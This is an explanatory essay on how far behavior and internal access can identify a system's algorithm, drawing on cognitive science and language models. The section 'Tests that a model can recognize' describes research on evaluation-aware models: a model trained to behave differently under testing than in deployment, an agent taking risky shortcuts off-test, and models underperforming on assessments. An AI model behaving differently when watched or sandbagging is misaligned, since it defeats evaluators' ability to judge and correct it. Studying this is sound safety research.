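# What behavioral tests and access to weights can show about an AI system's computation

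## Levels of description and kinds of access

Two systems can give the same answers but work them out in different ways. Cognitive scientists, who study the mind across psychology, linguistics, philosophy and computer science, have long asked how much an outside investigator can learn about how a system reaches its answers. For most of the field's history, they had little more than human behavior to go on. The same question now applies to artificial neural networks, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can test a language model much as psychologists test a person. If they have a copy of the model, they can also read every number it computes with, which nobody has been able to do with a brain.

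The question matters in practice because two methods that give the same answers on a test may give different answers outside it. Psychologists use "false-belief" tasks to find out whether a child can keep track of what somebody else believes. In one task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person expects to find inside. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, could pass such tasks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the task by making the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. In many such variants, the model answered as if the person's belief had not changed. Perhaps it had only learned the wording of a famous test. But a later group found that many of these errors went away once the text spelled out what a transparent bag lets people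 see, which suggests that the model had trouble with the properties of transparent bags rather than with beliefs. Both its right and wrong answers fit more than one account of its computation. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where the available evidence fits several incompatible accounts equally well.

### Marr's three levels

Most writing on the subject borrows its vocabulary from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose 1982 book distinguished three levels at which to describe any system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves, meaning which function from inputs to outputs it computes and why it computes that one. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the steps by which it gets from input to output. The implementation level covers the parts that carry out those steps, such as nerve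 cells, transistors or, in a neural network, units and weights.

Marr used a cash register as an illustration. It computes addition, and the "why" lies in rules that shoppers take for granted: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, and returning an item cancels its price. Those rules single out addition and exclude, for example, multiplication. The register may add decimal digits from right to left, carrying where necessary, and its hardware may be metal wheels or electronics. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm.

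The choice of three levels is partly a convention. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), listed four "nearly independent" levels, with an extra one between algorithm and hardware at which the algorithm becomes committed to particular mechanisms. Varma (2014) notes in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* that the leading cognitive theorists Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson each offered a parallel scheme. People drew the line between the function and the algorithm in much the same place whichever scheme they used, and that is the line that matters for evidence about AI systems.

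### Weak and strong equivalence

In Pylyshyn's terms, two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do it by the same algorithm over the same kind of representations. The philosopher David Buller explains in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that, when a system can run either of two weakly equivalent procedures, strong equivalence requires every intermediate state S under one procedure to have exactly one counterpart, f(S), under the other. Wherever one procedure leads from S₁ to S₂, the other must also lead from f(S₁) to f(S₂).

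Buller's example comes from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and then 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. One hypothesis is that it computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. A rival hypothesis has the same product but ends in + (2n − n). The two formulas give the same output for every input, and Flanagan was inclined to accept both as explanations of the computer's behavior. Buller objects that they are incompatible claims about the machine, because it doubles n under the second hypothesis but not under the first. Accepting both does no harm if we only want to predict the next output, but Buller is surely right if we want to know what will happen if the doubling routine breaks down.

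Two programs that each add two numbers between 00 and 99 illustrate what different kinds of evidence can do. The table program stores all 10,000 sums and, when the input is 27 and 38, looks up the entry in row 27, column 38. For the same input, the carry program adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries 1, adds 2, 3 and the carried 1, and returns 65.

A tester who sees only outputs could try all 10,000 pairs and would then know the function completely, but would have no reason to prefer one program over the other. Three-digit numbers might help. The table has no entry for 127 and 338, while the carry program returns 465 if its loop runs over as many digits as the input contains. Outputs can therefore separate two algorithms when the tester can try inputs outside the range on which they agree. However, a table of a million entries would match the carry program on three-digit numbers too.

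Running times are more informative. Pylyshyn (1984) uses table lookup as an example in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*. On a machine that can fetch an item by its address, a lookup takes roughly the same number of steps however many items the table holds. The carry program needs about twice as many steps for four-digit numbers as for two-digit ones. If carrying takes an additional step, the program will also be slower on 27 + 38 than on 21 + 34, where nothing carries. Raw times in milliseconds depend on the machine, so Pylyshyn looks at how the number of steps varies with the input.

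Even the pattern of response times can mislead. A programmer might write the carry program so that it always adds a carried digit, 0 or 1, and then 27 + 38 would take no longer than 21 + 34. The speed of the lookup also depends on the machine. Pylyshyn notes that on the theoretical device Alan Turing described, which keeps its symbols on one long tape, the number of steps in the same lookup grows as the square of the number of stored items. To infer an algorithm from times, then, one needs to know or assume which operations the machine performs in a single step. Pylyshyn calls these basic operations the functional architecture, and he proposed experimental tests for finding it.

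Someone who can read the code can tell the two programs apart in a minute. One file lists thousands of sums and does no arithmetic, while the other has a short loop and a variable for the carry. The reader can also predict the effect of tampering. Corrupting the table's entry for 27 and 38 makes one sum wrong. Deleting the carry step makes 4,500 of the 10,000 sums wrong, those where the last digits of the two numbers add up to ten or more.

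The carry program may well add 7 and 8 by consulting a table of 100 single-digit sums. Whether it is calculating or looking up answers depends on how finely one describes it, and Pylyshyn regarded choosing that level of detail as one of the hardest problems a theorist of cognition faces. The problem is milder for the adding programs than for a trained neural network, because a person wrote the programs' code and chose their steps and variable names, while nobody wrote the steps that a trained network carries out.

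### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are whole words, punctuation marks or fragments that need not mean anything. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of values that it learned in training. One can think of the vector as encoding what the token might mean.

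The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" occurred earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73 and 27 percent.

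A forward pass is one computation from the input tokens to the probabilities for the next token. The program that runs the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts another pass, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each token of that reasoning takes another pass.

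The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the vectors passing through it. During training, an automatic procedure compares the model's predictions with real text and repeatedly nudges billions of weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training, the weights stay fixed. Activations are temporary numbers that the model uses the weights to compute afresh for each input. In the carry program, the weights would correspond to the file on the disk, and the activations to the 5 and the carried 1 that sit in memory halfway through a sum.

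### Six kinds of evidence

An investigator of such a model may have any of the following kinds of access. They are listed from the model's behavior to its internals, except for the last, which concerns how the model was made.

| Evidence | What the investigator has | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Output text | The answers to chosen inputs | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | How probable the model made each possible next token, or the top few | Grey-box |
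| Chain of thought | The reasoning text before the answer | Black-box, if the provider shows it |
| Activations | The temporary numbers in every layer, for any input | White-box |
| Weights | All the learned numbers, and the freedom to change them | White-box |
| Training data and history | The texts, the training objective, and saved copies from earlier stages | The developer's records |

Deeper levels of description are not always harder to access. A chain of thought is output text that the public can often read. It counts as a deeper level than other output because it looks like a record of intermediate steps, though people dispute whether it is one. Training data may be unavailable even to people who hold the weights, since developers who publish a model's weights often keep the data private.

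Knowing what a network was trained on can turn its outputs into evidence about its algorithm. Suppose a network gets all 10,000 two-digit sums right. If its training data contained all of them, it may have memorized the answers. If the data contained only 3,000, memorizing sums can't be the whole explanation, because the network also gets the other 7,000 right. Critics of GPT-4's results on false-belief tasks similarly argued that the published tasks had probably been in its training data, so a high score was weak evidence of anything beyond recall.

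The phrase "black box" has two meanings, which causes some confusion. When it describes access, it means that the investigator sees only a model's outputs. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply it to any model whose operations people cannot easily understand by inspection. In that sense, nearly every neural network is a black box, even when the investigator has its weights.

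### An exact implementation without an algorithm

Language models keep turning out to have abilities that nobody predicted from the training objective, the data and the architecture together, even though the models seem unusually easy to describe in Marr's terms. Keller and Eisenmann go through the levels. Engineers understand the hardware. The software specifies exactly the series of matrix multiplications that turns input into output. The developers chose the training objective, so they should know what problem the model solves.

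Marr's levels can describe how a system learns without describing what the trained network computes. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied the levels to the Deep Q-Network, a system that learned to play Atari video games. They put the goal of choosing actions that maximize reward at the computational level. They put Q-learning, a rule for improving estimates of future reward, at the algorithmic level, and the neural network and other software choices at the implementation level. This is a sensible way to sort arguments about how to build a learning system. One of those arguments is the complaint that the system does not really know what a paddle or a ball is in the game *Breakout*. A critic can direct that complaint at the goal, which is defined without reference to objects, or at the type of network. In either case, we still would not know whether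 some pattern of activations in the trained network keeps track of the ball.

Davies and Khakzar argue more generally that without some interpretation of a trained network's internal states, Marr's levels apply to it only trivially. One can call its vectors the representations and its forward pass the algorithm. But like the adding programs, two networks with the same architecture could add by different methods, one having memorized the 10,000 sums and the other having learned to carry. Both would run the same code and differ only in their weights, which a reader would see as long lists of decimals in either case. "Its algorithm is the forward pass" would be true of both, so it can't tell us which method a given network uses. Davies and Khakzar divide the missing work into semantic interpretation, which means identifying what properties the internal states represent, and algorithmic interpretation,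 which means identifying what operations the network performs on them. They think recent methods have made both possible.

Researchers studying a neural network have its complete machinery from the start, whereas cognitive scientists had plenty of behavioral data but only patchy knowledge of the brain's machinery. What the researchers still lack is the level of description between the machinery and the behavior. They often compare their task to reverse-engineering a compiled program, one that a computer has translated from readable code into machine instructions. The comparison may be too hopeful, because somebody laid out the steps of a compiled program in its source code. A trained network never had such a source, and nothing guarantees that it contains a short, tidy algorithm.

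Researchers have drawn four different conclusions about what evidence can show about a system's algorithm. John Anderson argued in 1978 that behavior alone can never identify the algorithm behind human cognition, because no number of behavioral tests can distinguish two models that behave alike. Pylyshyn replied that there are several kinds of behavior, and that well-designed experiments can reveal the algorithm by treating some of them as signs of the underlying process. Researchers who study the inside of networks, including Davies and Khakzar, hold that one has to examine a model's internals to learn what it represents and which steps it takes, though Davies and Khakzar regard behavioral study as a complement. Others answer that even a complete record of weights and activations can fit several incompatible algorithms, because someone still has to choose how to map the numbers to steps.

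## The argument that behavior leaves the algorithm open

The argument that behavior doesn't determine the algorithm began with the study of machines. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine by feeding it symbols and recording its outputs, without looking inside. Each of Moore's machines has a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines its output, and its current state and the input symbol together determine its next state.

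Moore proved that no finite experiment can distinguish one such machine from all others. For any experiment, some different machine would give exactly the same results as the original but differ from it in a longer experiment. For example, suppose a machine with two states receives a stream of 0s and 1s and shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. An experimenter feeds it 1,000 symbols and finds no mistakes. A machine with roughly 2,000 states could give the same outputs while also counting the symbols, then show "even" from the 1,001st symbol onward. A similar machine with a larger counter would pass a test of 10,000 symbols.

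This changes if the experimenter knows that the machine has at most n states and can restart it at will. Trying every string of 2n − 1 symbols is then enough to determine how it would respond to any string. The unknown machine and a candidate with the same limit have at most 2n states between them, which can be sorted into groups that strings of a given length can't tell apart. If adding a symbol to that length splits no group, longer strings won't split any either. Each added symbol must therefore split at least one group until splitting stops, and 2n states allow at most 2n − 1 splits. For the odd-or-even machine, the eight strings of three symbols are enough, because the limit of two states excludes every rival with a counter.

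The number of input strings to try rises steeply with the number of states. With two input symbols, there are 524,288 strings for a machine with ten states and about 8 × 10⁵⁹ for one with a hundred. Moore showed that cleverer experiments cannot always avoid this, using machines that work like combination locks. If a lock opens only for one long sequence, testers cannot distinguish it from a lock that never opens until they try that sequence. A language model on a digital computer also has finitely many states, but too many for this fact to help in practice.

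Even an experimenter who completed every necessary test would have learned only the function. A four-state machine could count the 1s in a cycle of four (0, 1, 2, 3, 0, ...) and show "odd" at 1 and 3. No experiment of any length can distinguish it from the two-state machine, which tracks only whether the count is odd or even. Identifying the algorithm therefore takes two inferences, one from a finite test to the function and another from the function to the algorithm. Moore's theorem mainly concerns the first. Psychologists came to the second through an argument about mental images.

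### Anderson's recoding argument

Some psychologists held that when people picture their living room, they use an internal format that works like a picture, with points laid out in space. Others held that the image consists of propositions, abstract statements such as "the lamp stands left of the sofa", in the same format as verbal facts. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) reviewed the experiments offered for each side. He repeatedly found that the evidence bore on a process but not on the format, because a different process working on the other format would have produced the same result. Experiments can therefore test a representation only together with the processes that use it.

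He then gave a general proof. An encoding process E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation I, a process T turns one representation into another, and a decoding process D turns a representation into a response. Let f be a one-to-one rule that translates every representation in the theory into another format, and suppose that a computer could also calculate the reverse translation, f⁻¹. A rival theory can then encode the stimulus as f(I) and use the process T* = fTf⁻¹, which, read from right to left, translates back to the original format, applies T, and translates forward again. Given f(I), this yields f(T(I)), the translation of the original theory's representation at that point. Decoding with Df⁻¹ gives the same response. The two theories therefore agree on every stimulus and pass through matching steps.

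A slide rule, which multiplies by adding logarithms, shows that a recoded process need not be more complicated than the original. Suppose the original process multiplies a number by 3, and f replaces each number with its base-10 logarithm. Taken literally, T* turns the logarithm 2 back into 100, multiplies by 3 to get 300, and takes the logarithm again to get about 2.477. Adding 0.477 to the logarithm gives the same result in one step.

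Anderson's example was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. People take longer the further the letter is from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. In the pictorial theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, rotates the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In Anderson's propositional theory, the mind describes an R by its six line segments, their lengths and junctions, and the angles of its main points relative to an axis. Under the formula fTf⁻¹, it would rebuild the grid, rotate it and describe it again at each step. But only the orientation angle in the description changes, so the mind could instead alter that angle a little at a time. Anderson thought a slowly changing angle was no more arbitrary than a slowly turning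 picture, and he found the propositional version somewhat more plausible.

The proof requires the other format to preserve every distinction the original makes, a condition Anderson called the preservation of internal distinctions. A format that recorded a letter's name and tilt but not its handedness could not mimic the grid, whatever process was used with it, because the handedness would be lost. Behavior can therefore refute a claim about what a system represents even when it can't distinguish between two formats that hold the same information.

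Since each state I has exactly one counterpart f(I), and the steps correspond, Anderson's two theories pass the step-by-step test that Buller set for strong equivalence. They differ in the kind of representation, and in the finer steps if the rival actually translates back and forth. Anderson agreed with people who felt that such a close match between operations makes the difference between the theories almost meaningless. His theorem therefore casts much less doubt on what behavior can show about the order of the main steps than on what it can show about the format of the representations.

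### How far the replies succeed

In 1979, Hayes-Roth argued in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson had committed five fallacies and that his theorem did not support the conclusions he drew from it. Pylyshyn also objected that year. According to Buller, Pylyshyn thought the main way to choose among programs with the same behavior was "relative complexity evidence", which is evidence about how much more work some inputs take than others. Mimicry therefore did not impress him, because the translation it relies on takes work.

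Anderson saw that if T* is literally three operations, the rival must complete all three in the time the original takes for one, and he assumed that the rival's operations run fast enough. Suppose a rotation step takes 20 milliseconds for any figure, while translating there and back adds 2 milliseconds for every line segment. A figure with three segments then needs 26 milliseconds per step, and one with twelve needs 44. No uniform speed-up brings both down to 20. A defender of the rival would have to say that the mind runs faster on complicated figures by just the amount needed to hide the translation, and nobody would believe that without independent evidence.

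The critics therefore have a good case against the theorem as a guarantee about response times. The recoding guarantees equal answers, but equal times require extra assumptions about speed. Anderson conceded that knowledge of the physiology might rule out such assumptions, but added that psychologists in 1978 did not have that knowledge. He also pointed out that in practice a simpler T* had always turned up, as with the orientation angle, so the rival needed no special assumptions about speed. The critics' point about timing does not apply to those cases, and it does not show that behavior picks out a single format.

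A different complaint was that one theory had predicted the results while the other had to adapt to them. Anderson answered that theorists often "intuit" a result from talk of pictures without deriving it, and that a genuine prediction supports the representation and the process as a pair. He did allow that repeated patching makes a theory less believable. Efficiency counted for him too. Cooper and Podgorny had found that people recognize polygons with 24 corners as fast as polygons with six, whereas matching verbal material seemed to take longer as it grew more complex. A theory with one format for everything could reproduce this by supposing that the mind holds back its fast parallel matching whenever the material is verbal, and Anderson called that assumption outrageously inefficient. (He also doubted the polygon result, because the wrong answers for the more complex polygons had more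 corners out of place, so people could get by with remembering a smaller share of them.)

By the end, the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that input-output data alone leave the format open and that further considerations can narrow the choice, but they disagreed about how much. Anderson thought that parsimony and efficiency might show whether the mind has one format or several, but not what the formats are. He made an exception for decisive physiological data. If scientists could open the brain and watch it operate on pictures or propositions, that would seem to settle the matter, though he thought such data unlikely.

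### Response times can be mimicked too

Anderson mentioned another dispute that behavioral evidence had not settled, about whether people process several items one at a time or all at once. In the early 1970s, the psychologist James Townsend proved that serial and parallel processes can produce identical response times. His proof matters here because it does not rely on an implausible translation step.

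Suppose that a person must check two items, A and B, and responds when both are done. In the parallel process, work on both starts together. The time each takes follows an exponential distribution, meaning that an unfinished item is just as likely to finish in the next instant however long the work has lasted. A finishes at a rate of 2 per second, taking half a second on average, and B at a rate of 1 per second, taking a full second on average. While both are running, the rate at which either one finishes is 2 + 1 = 3 per second, and A finishes first with probability 2/3. The remaining item then continues at its own rate, which is 1 for B and 2 for A.

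Now let a serial process imitate this. It starts with A with probability 2/3 and with B otherwise, and completes its first item at rate 3 whichever it is. If B is left over it works at rate 1, and if A is left over it works at rate 2. The probability density for A finishing at time a and B at a later time b is

- parallel: 2e^(−2a) × e^(−b)
- serial: 2/3 × 3e^(−3a) × e^(−(b−a)), which multiplies out to the same expression.

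The calculation for B finishing first works the same way. Both processes take 7/6 of a second on average. They also have the same distribution of times and finishing orders, so collecting more data of this sort would never distinguish them.

Oddly, the serial process handles B at rate 3 when B comes first and at rate 1 when B comes second. If we required each item to have the same rate in either position, 2 for A and 1 for B, the average would be 1.5 seconds and the match would fail. Mimicry therefore depends on what the theorist is free to adjust. If there is an independent reason to fix the rates, the same response times can again help tell the processes apart.

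A parallel process of this kind cannot imitate every serial process. In the parallel process, the time of the first finish is unrelated to which item finishes first. A serial process can complete A quickly when it starts with A and B slowly when it starts with B. An experimenter who could observe individual finishing times and found such a difference could rule out the simple parallel account.

Townsend's result also means that search times rising in a straight line don't show that people check items one by one. If one to four items take 40, 80, 120 and 160 milliseconds, people could be checking each item in turn for 40 milliseconds, or they could be working on all the items at once with a fixed capacity of 25 completions per second, shared equally among the unfinished items. With four items, the first would finish after 40 milliseconds on average. The remaining three would then share the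 whole capacity, so the next would take another 40, and so on to a total of 160. The straight line does exclude a parallel process in which each item keeps the full rate of 25 per second however many others there are, because that process would take 40, 60, 73 and 83 milliseconds. Saul Sternberg tried to learn more from response times with his additive-factors method, which combines changes to different stages of a task.

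### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that the difference between two processes matters even when they give the same answers. Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether its typed conversation passes for a person's. Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing and storing the list in a machine. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line, until the hour is up.

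The machine is built to converse as sensibly as its programmers could, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster. If he is right, whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. Someone who cares only about how the machine converses during the hour has no reason to agree. The intuition is more convincing for anyone who wants to know what the machine would do in the 61st minute, when it has no entries left.

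One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Suppose that a judge's opening message has 100 tokens, and that only ten choices make sense at each position. That gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible openings, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, which is fair for a claim about the concept of intelligence, but size matters a great deal for evidence about actual systems. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it answers sensibly on openings sampled from anywhere in that set, it can't be looking them up in a list and must be using regularities that many inputs share. A limit on memory therefore lets a tester rule out the complete table, just as Moore's limit on states lets an experimenter rule out the machine with the counter. It doesn't rule out a partial table that covers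 only well-known test questions.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Developers and governments rely heavily on behavioral evaluations to judge whether an AI model is safe to release. Every such evaluation is finite, so Moore's theorem applies, but testers can still draw useful conclusions if they give up certainty. If a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from those a model will face in use and sees no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in at least 95 percent of such samples. This inference holds only if the test requests resemble the later ones and the model treats both alike, which a model that can recognize a test might not do.

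Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned this worry into a formal result about alignment, a model's adherence to the norms its developers intended. An alignment hypothesis θ fixes the model's policy, meaning the probability of each action given the interaction so far, h, and a further signal, z. A model is "evaluation-aware" if its policy depends on a signal that carries any information about whether the model is being tested. The definition requires no self-awareness or intent, so a model would qualify if its policy depended on an unusual prompt format that is common in tests.

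The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions, that the hypotheses include policies that can depend on z, and that two different hypotheses have policies that coincide on everything the evaluator observes and diverge elsewhere. Every possible test record is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, so no rule for reading the records can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, and describes a passed test as showing that a policy belongs to a class of policies that look alike under that test.

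The conclusion is correct, but the third assumption already contains nearly all of it. An evaluator can't distinguish two policies that behave the same wherever the evaluator looks, and the proof would still hold if neither policy used z. To that extent, the theorem restates Moore's. Test recognition adds a reason to expect such a pair of policies to exist, and a reason why more tests of a recognizable kind may not expose the difference. How likely training is to produce the bad policy is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theorem.

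Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that cross a 10 × 10 grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails mark the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava regardless, and another takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are sparse. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent, so the dangerous agent looked marginally safer. In deployment, the figures were 0.024 and 48.381 percent. No amount of further testing with guardrails would have separated the agents, but a fairly modest change to the tests would have. A tester who tried ten episodes under deployment conditions would have had a 99.9 percent chance of seeing the dangerous agent fail at least once.

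For a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 1,500 examples. The model was to print a label for refusing if the opening instructions announced an evaluation, and a label for complying if they announced deployment. It printed the right label for every new request. Santos-Grueiro takes the ease of the training as an answer to people who expect a preference for simple solutions to keep such conditional behavior out of trained models. This is only a partial answer, because the experiment shows that a small model can learn the behavior when trained to, but not whether the behavior would arise in training that aims at something else.

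The switch was also brittle. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the opening instructions without changing their meaning, the model printed the intended label in 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. It refused in 458 of the 1,440 cases meant to suggest evaluation and in 501 of the 1,440 meant to suggest deployment, and complied once. It had evidently learned the exact wording of two messages, not a general notion of being tested. An evaluator who tried a few paraphrases would have noticed a problem, although a model that recognized its situation more reliably would be harder to catch. Santos-Grueiro cites earlier studies in which models did adapt to assessment settings, for instance by underperforming.

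Santos-Grueiro derives an upper limit on how much a model's behavior can differ between testing and deployment, based on how much the available cues reveal. If the two settings are equally likely beforehand, then V ≤ √(2I), where V is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions and I is the information that the cues carry about the setting. A single cue that indicates the right setting 55 percent of the time carries about 0.005 units of information (in natural logarithms). The limit is then 0.10, so the chance of refusing a request, for example, could differ by at most ten percentage points. For a cue that is right 90 percent of the time, the limit is 86 points, which constrains behavior very little.

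This gives evaluators a reason to make tests resemble ordinary use as closely as they can. If no cue distinguished the two, the model could not behave differently on average. But if one deployed conversation in a million contains a phrase that never occurs in tests, the phrase reveals almost nothing about the setting on average, so the limit is close to zero, and a model could still do something disastrous whenever the phrase appears. As with Moore's combination lock, tests would miss this behavior unless they included the right sequence. Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators should also record internal activations, since two policies with the same tested outputs may compute them differently. Santos-Grueiro also grants that current methods of interpreting activations may not be good enough for firm guarantees.

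### What behavior does establish

None of these arguments casts doubt on a demonstrated success. If a model writes a working program for a task nobody had set before, it can write that program, whatever algorithm it uses. Finding out how far the ability extends takes further tests on inputs the model cannot have memorized. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, may have it and not use it under test, or may have misunderstood the question, as seems to have happened with the transparent popcorn bag. This matters most for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where failure is the reassuring result.

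Behavior also rules out many algorithms at once. Anderson stressed that his theorem left every individual theory open to refutation, because most theories make different predictions, and an experiment that refutes one theory refutes all its equivalents. In the search example, times of 40, 80, 120 and 160 milliseconds rule out the parallel process in which every item keeps its full rate. They also rule out the serial process that Townsend's construction would produce to imitate it, and any recoding of either process, proposed or not, that keeps the same timing.

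## The argument that well-designed experiments reach the algorithm

Psychologists who infer mental processes from behavior generally accept that one result can't identify an algorithm. They argue that a theory of a process makes many predictions, about speed, errors and the effect of instructions, and that researchers can design experiments for which the leading theories predict different results. If the results rule out enough theories, the remaining ones may have so much in common that we have learned how the process works.

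### Sternberg's memory search

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed eight students a series of one to six digits and then a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. They pulled the wrong lever in only 1.3 percent of trials, so almost all the evidence about the process came from their response times. The average response took about 397 milliseconds plus 38 milliseconds for each digit in the series, and this straight line accounted for 99.4 percent of the variance in the average times.

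Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, taking about 38 milliseconds per comparison. The 397 milliseconds cover everything that doesn't depend on the length of the series, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever. The students said that they silently rehearsed the digits, but people can silently say digit names only about a quarter as fast as this search, so the rehearsal was probably a separate process. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits for a whole block of trials. The slope was again 38 milliseconds, so practice with a set had not made the search faster.

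Sternberg concluded that people search the whole series even after finding a match. If they stopped at a match, a search through six digits in memory would need 3.5 comparisons on average when the test digit is there and six when it isn't, so "yes" would take about 530 milliseconds and "no" about 625. More generally, the line for "yes" would rise half as steeply as the line for "no". For series of two to six digits, however, the measured slopes differed by only 3 milliseconds per digit, which is within the margin of error. Searching the whole series could save time if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the search, because then it is quicker to check once at the end.

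Sternberg also considered a parallel search that waits for the slowest comparison. If the comparison times are independent, there is a mathematical limit to how much the average time can rise with the number of digits, and the students' times exceeded it. As Townsend's result implies, a parallel search with a fixed, shared capacity is not subject to this limit, but it too would produce a "yes" line with half the slope of the "no" line if it stopped at the first match. On the simplest version of either account, then, people search to the end, and it remains open only whether they make the comparisons one at a time or in parallel.

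Emory University's teaching page *Scanning Short-Term Memory* reports that a 2016 review of the rival explanations still favored a serial search of the whole series. Sternberg wrote that review himself, so it is hardly neutral.

### Additive factors

Sternberg turned this way of reasoning into a general technique, the additive-factor method, in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). The experimenter changes two features of a task and checks whether their effects on average response time add up. Suppose people first identify the test digit and then search the remembered series. Smudging the digit should slow identification, and a longer series should slow the search. If smudging adds 60 milliseconds to identification, it will add 60 whether the series has one digit or six. But if people compare the smudged image itself with each remembered digit, and each comparison takes 10 milliseconds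 longer, the delay will grow from 10 milliseconds for one digit to 60 for six.

In an experiment of this kind, Sternberg laid a pattern over some of the digits. He concluded that people first encode the digit in a more abstract form and then compare that form with memory. The experiment therefore gives evidence about what people compare as well as the order of the steps.

The same reasoning applies to errors, as *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing* explains for a task in which people must recall a set of items before searching it. A correct answer requires both steps to succeed, so its probability is the chance that the first step succeeds multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did. If one change to the task lowers the first chance from 100 to 90 percent, and another lowers the second from 100 to 80 percent, making both changes should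 lower the probability of a correct answer to 72 percent. This version could be useful for language models because it doesn't require measuring response times.

Additive effects don't prove that the steps happen one after another. *Reading Aloud* describes the main alternative, a cascade, in which each process passes on partial results as soon as it has any. In *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, Sternberg (2013) accepts that some cascades produce additive effects on average reaction times, and says that additivity is evidence for separate stages but doesn't imply them. Researchers can sometimes learn more from other features of the same data. For example, if two stages take independent amounts of time, the variances of those times should add up as well as the averages.

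Sternberg also points out that every alternative known to produce additive averages still contains distinct processes, with each experimental change affecting only one of them. Additivity is therefore better evidence for two separate processes than for one finishing before the other starts. Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney had claimed that a single process could also produce additive averages, using the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a printed word and slow down if the word names a different color. Sternberg checked their simulation and found that the delay from a conflicting word varied between 1.00 and 1.77 units as the color became more or less vivid. If the effects were additive, the delay would have stayed the same, so the simulation didn't support the claim.

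### Pylyshyn's two tests

Pylyshyn proposed two tests for strong equivalence between a computer program and a person. The first checks whether inputs that take a person longer also take the program correspondingly more steps. A program that stored each remembered digit at its own address could do Sternberg's task perfectly, but it would fail this test because it would need the same number of steps for one digit as for six, while people take longer for six. A program that scanned the whole series would pass whether it scanned forwards or backwards, so the test can rule out some algorithms but can't determine exactly which one a person uses.

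Pylyshyn's second test aims to identify the mind's functional architecture, the operations that count as single steps. He called a function "cognitively impenetrable" if a person's goals, beliefs and knowledge cannot influence it. Only such functions can belong to this fixed architecture, and anything that changes with what a person believes or wants must come from the representations and algorithms that run on it. The Müller-Lyer illusion passes the test because its arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer even to people who know that the lines are equal.

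Pylyshyn used the test against the pictorial theory of mental images. People who pictured a map took longer to shift their attention between places that were further apart. Supporters of the theory took this to mean that the image is laid out in space. Pylyshyn replied that people know longer journeys take more time, and may imagine the shift taking longer for that reason. He reported that distance no longer affected the time when people imagined a light going out in one place and coming on in another. If a change of instructions can remove the delay, the delay can't come from a fixed property of the medium.

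In this test, a change shows that a function is not fixed, but finding no change may only mean that nobody has tried the right instruction. For language models, the prompt can serve as the instructions. No prompt changes how the tokenizer splits a text, so the tokenizer is fixed. Whether the model answers at once or writes out intermediate steps depends on the prompt, so that is not fixed.

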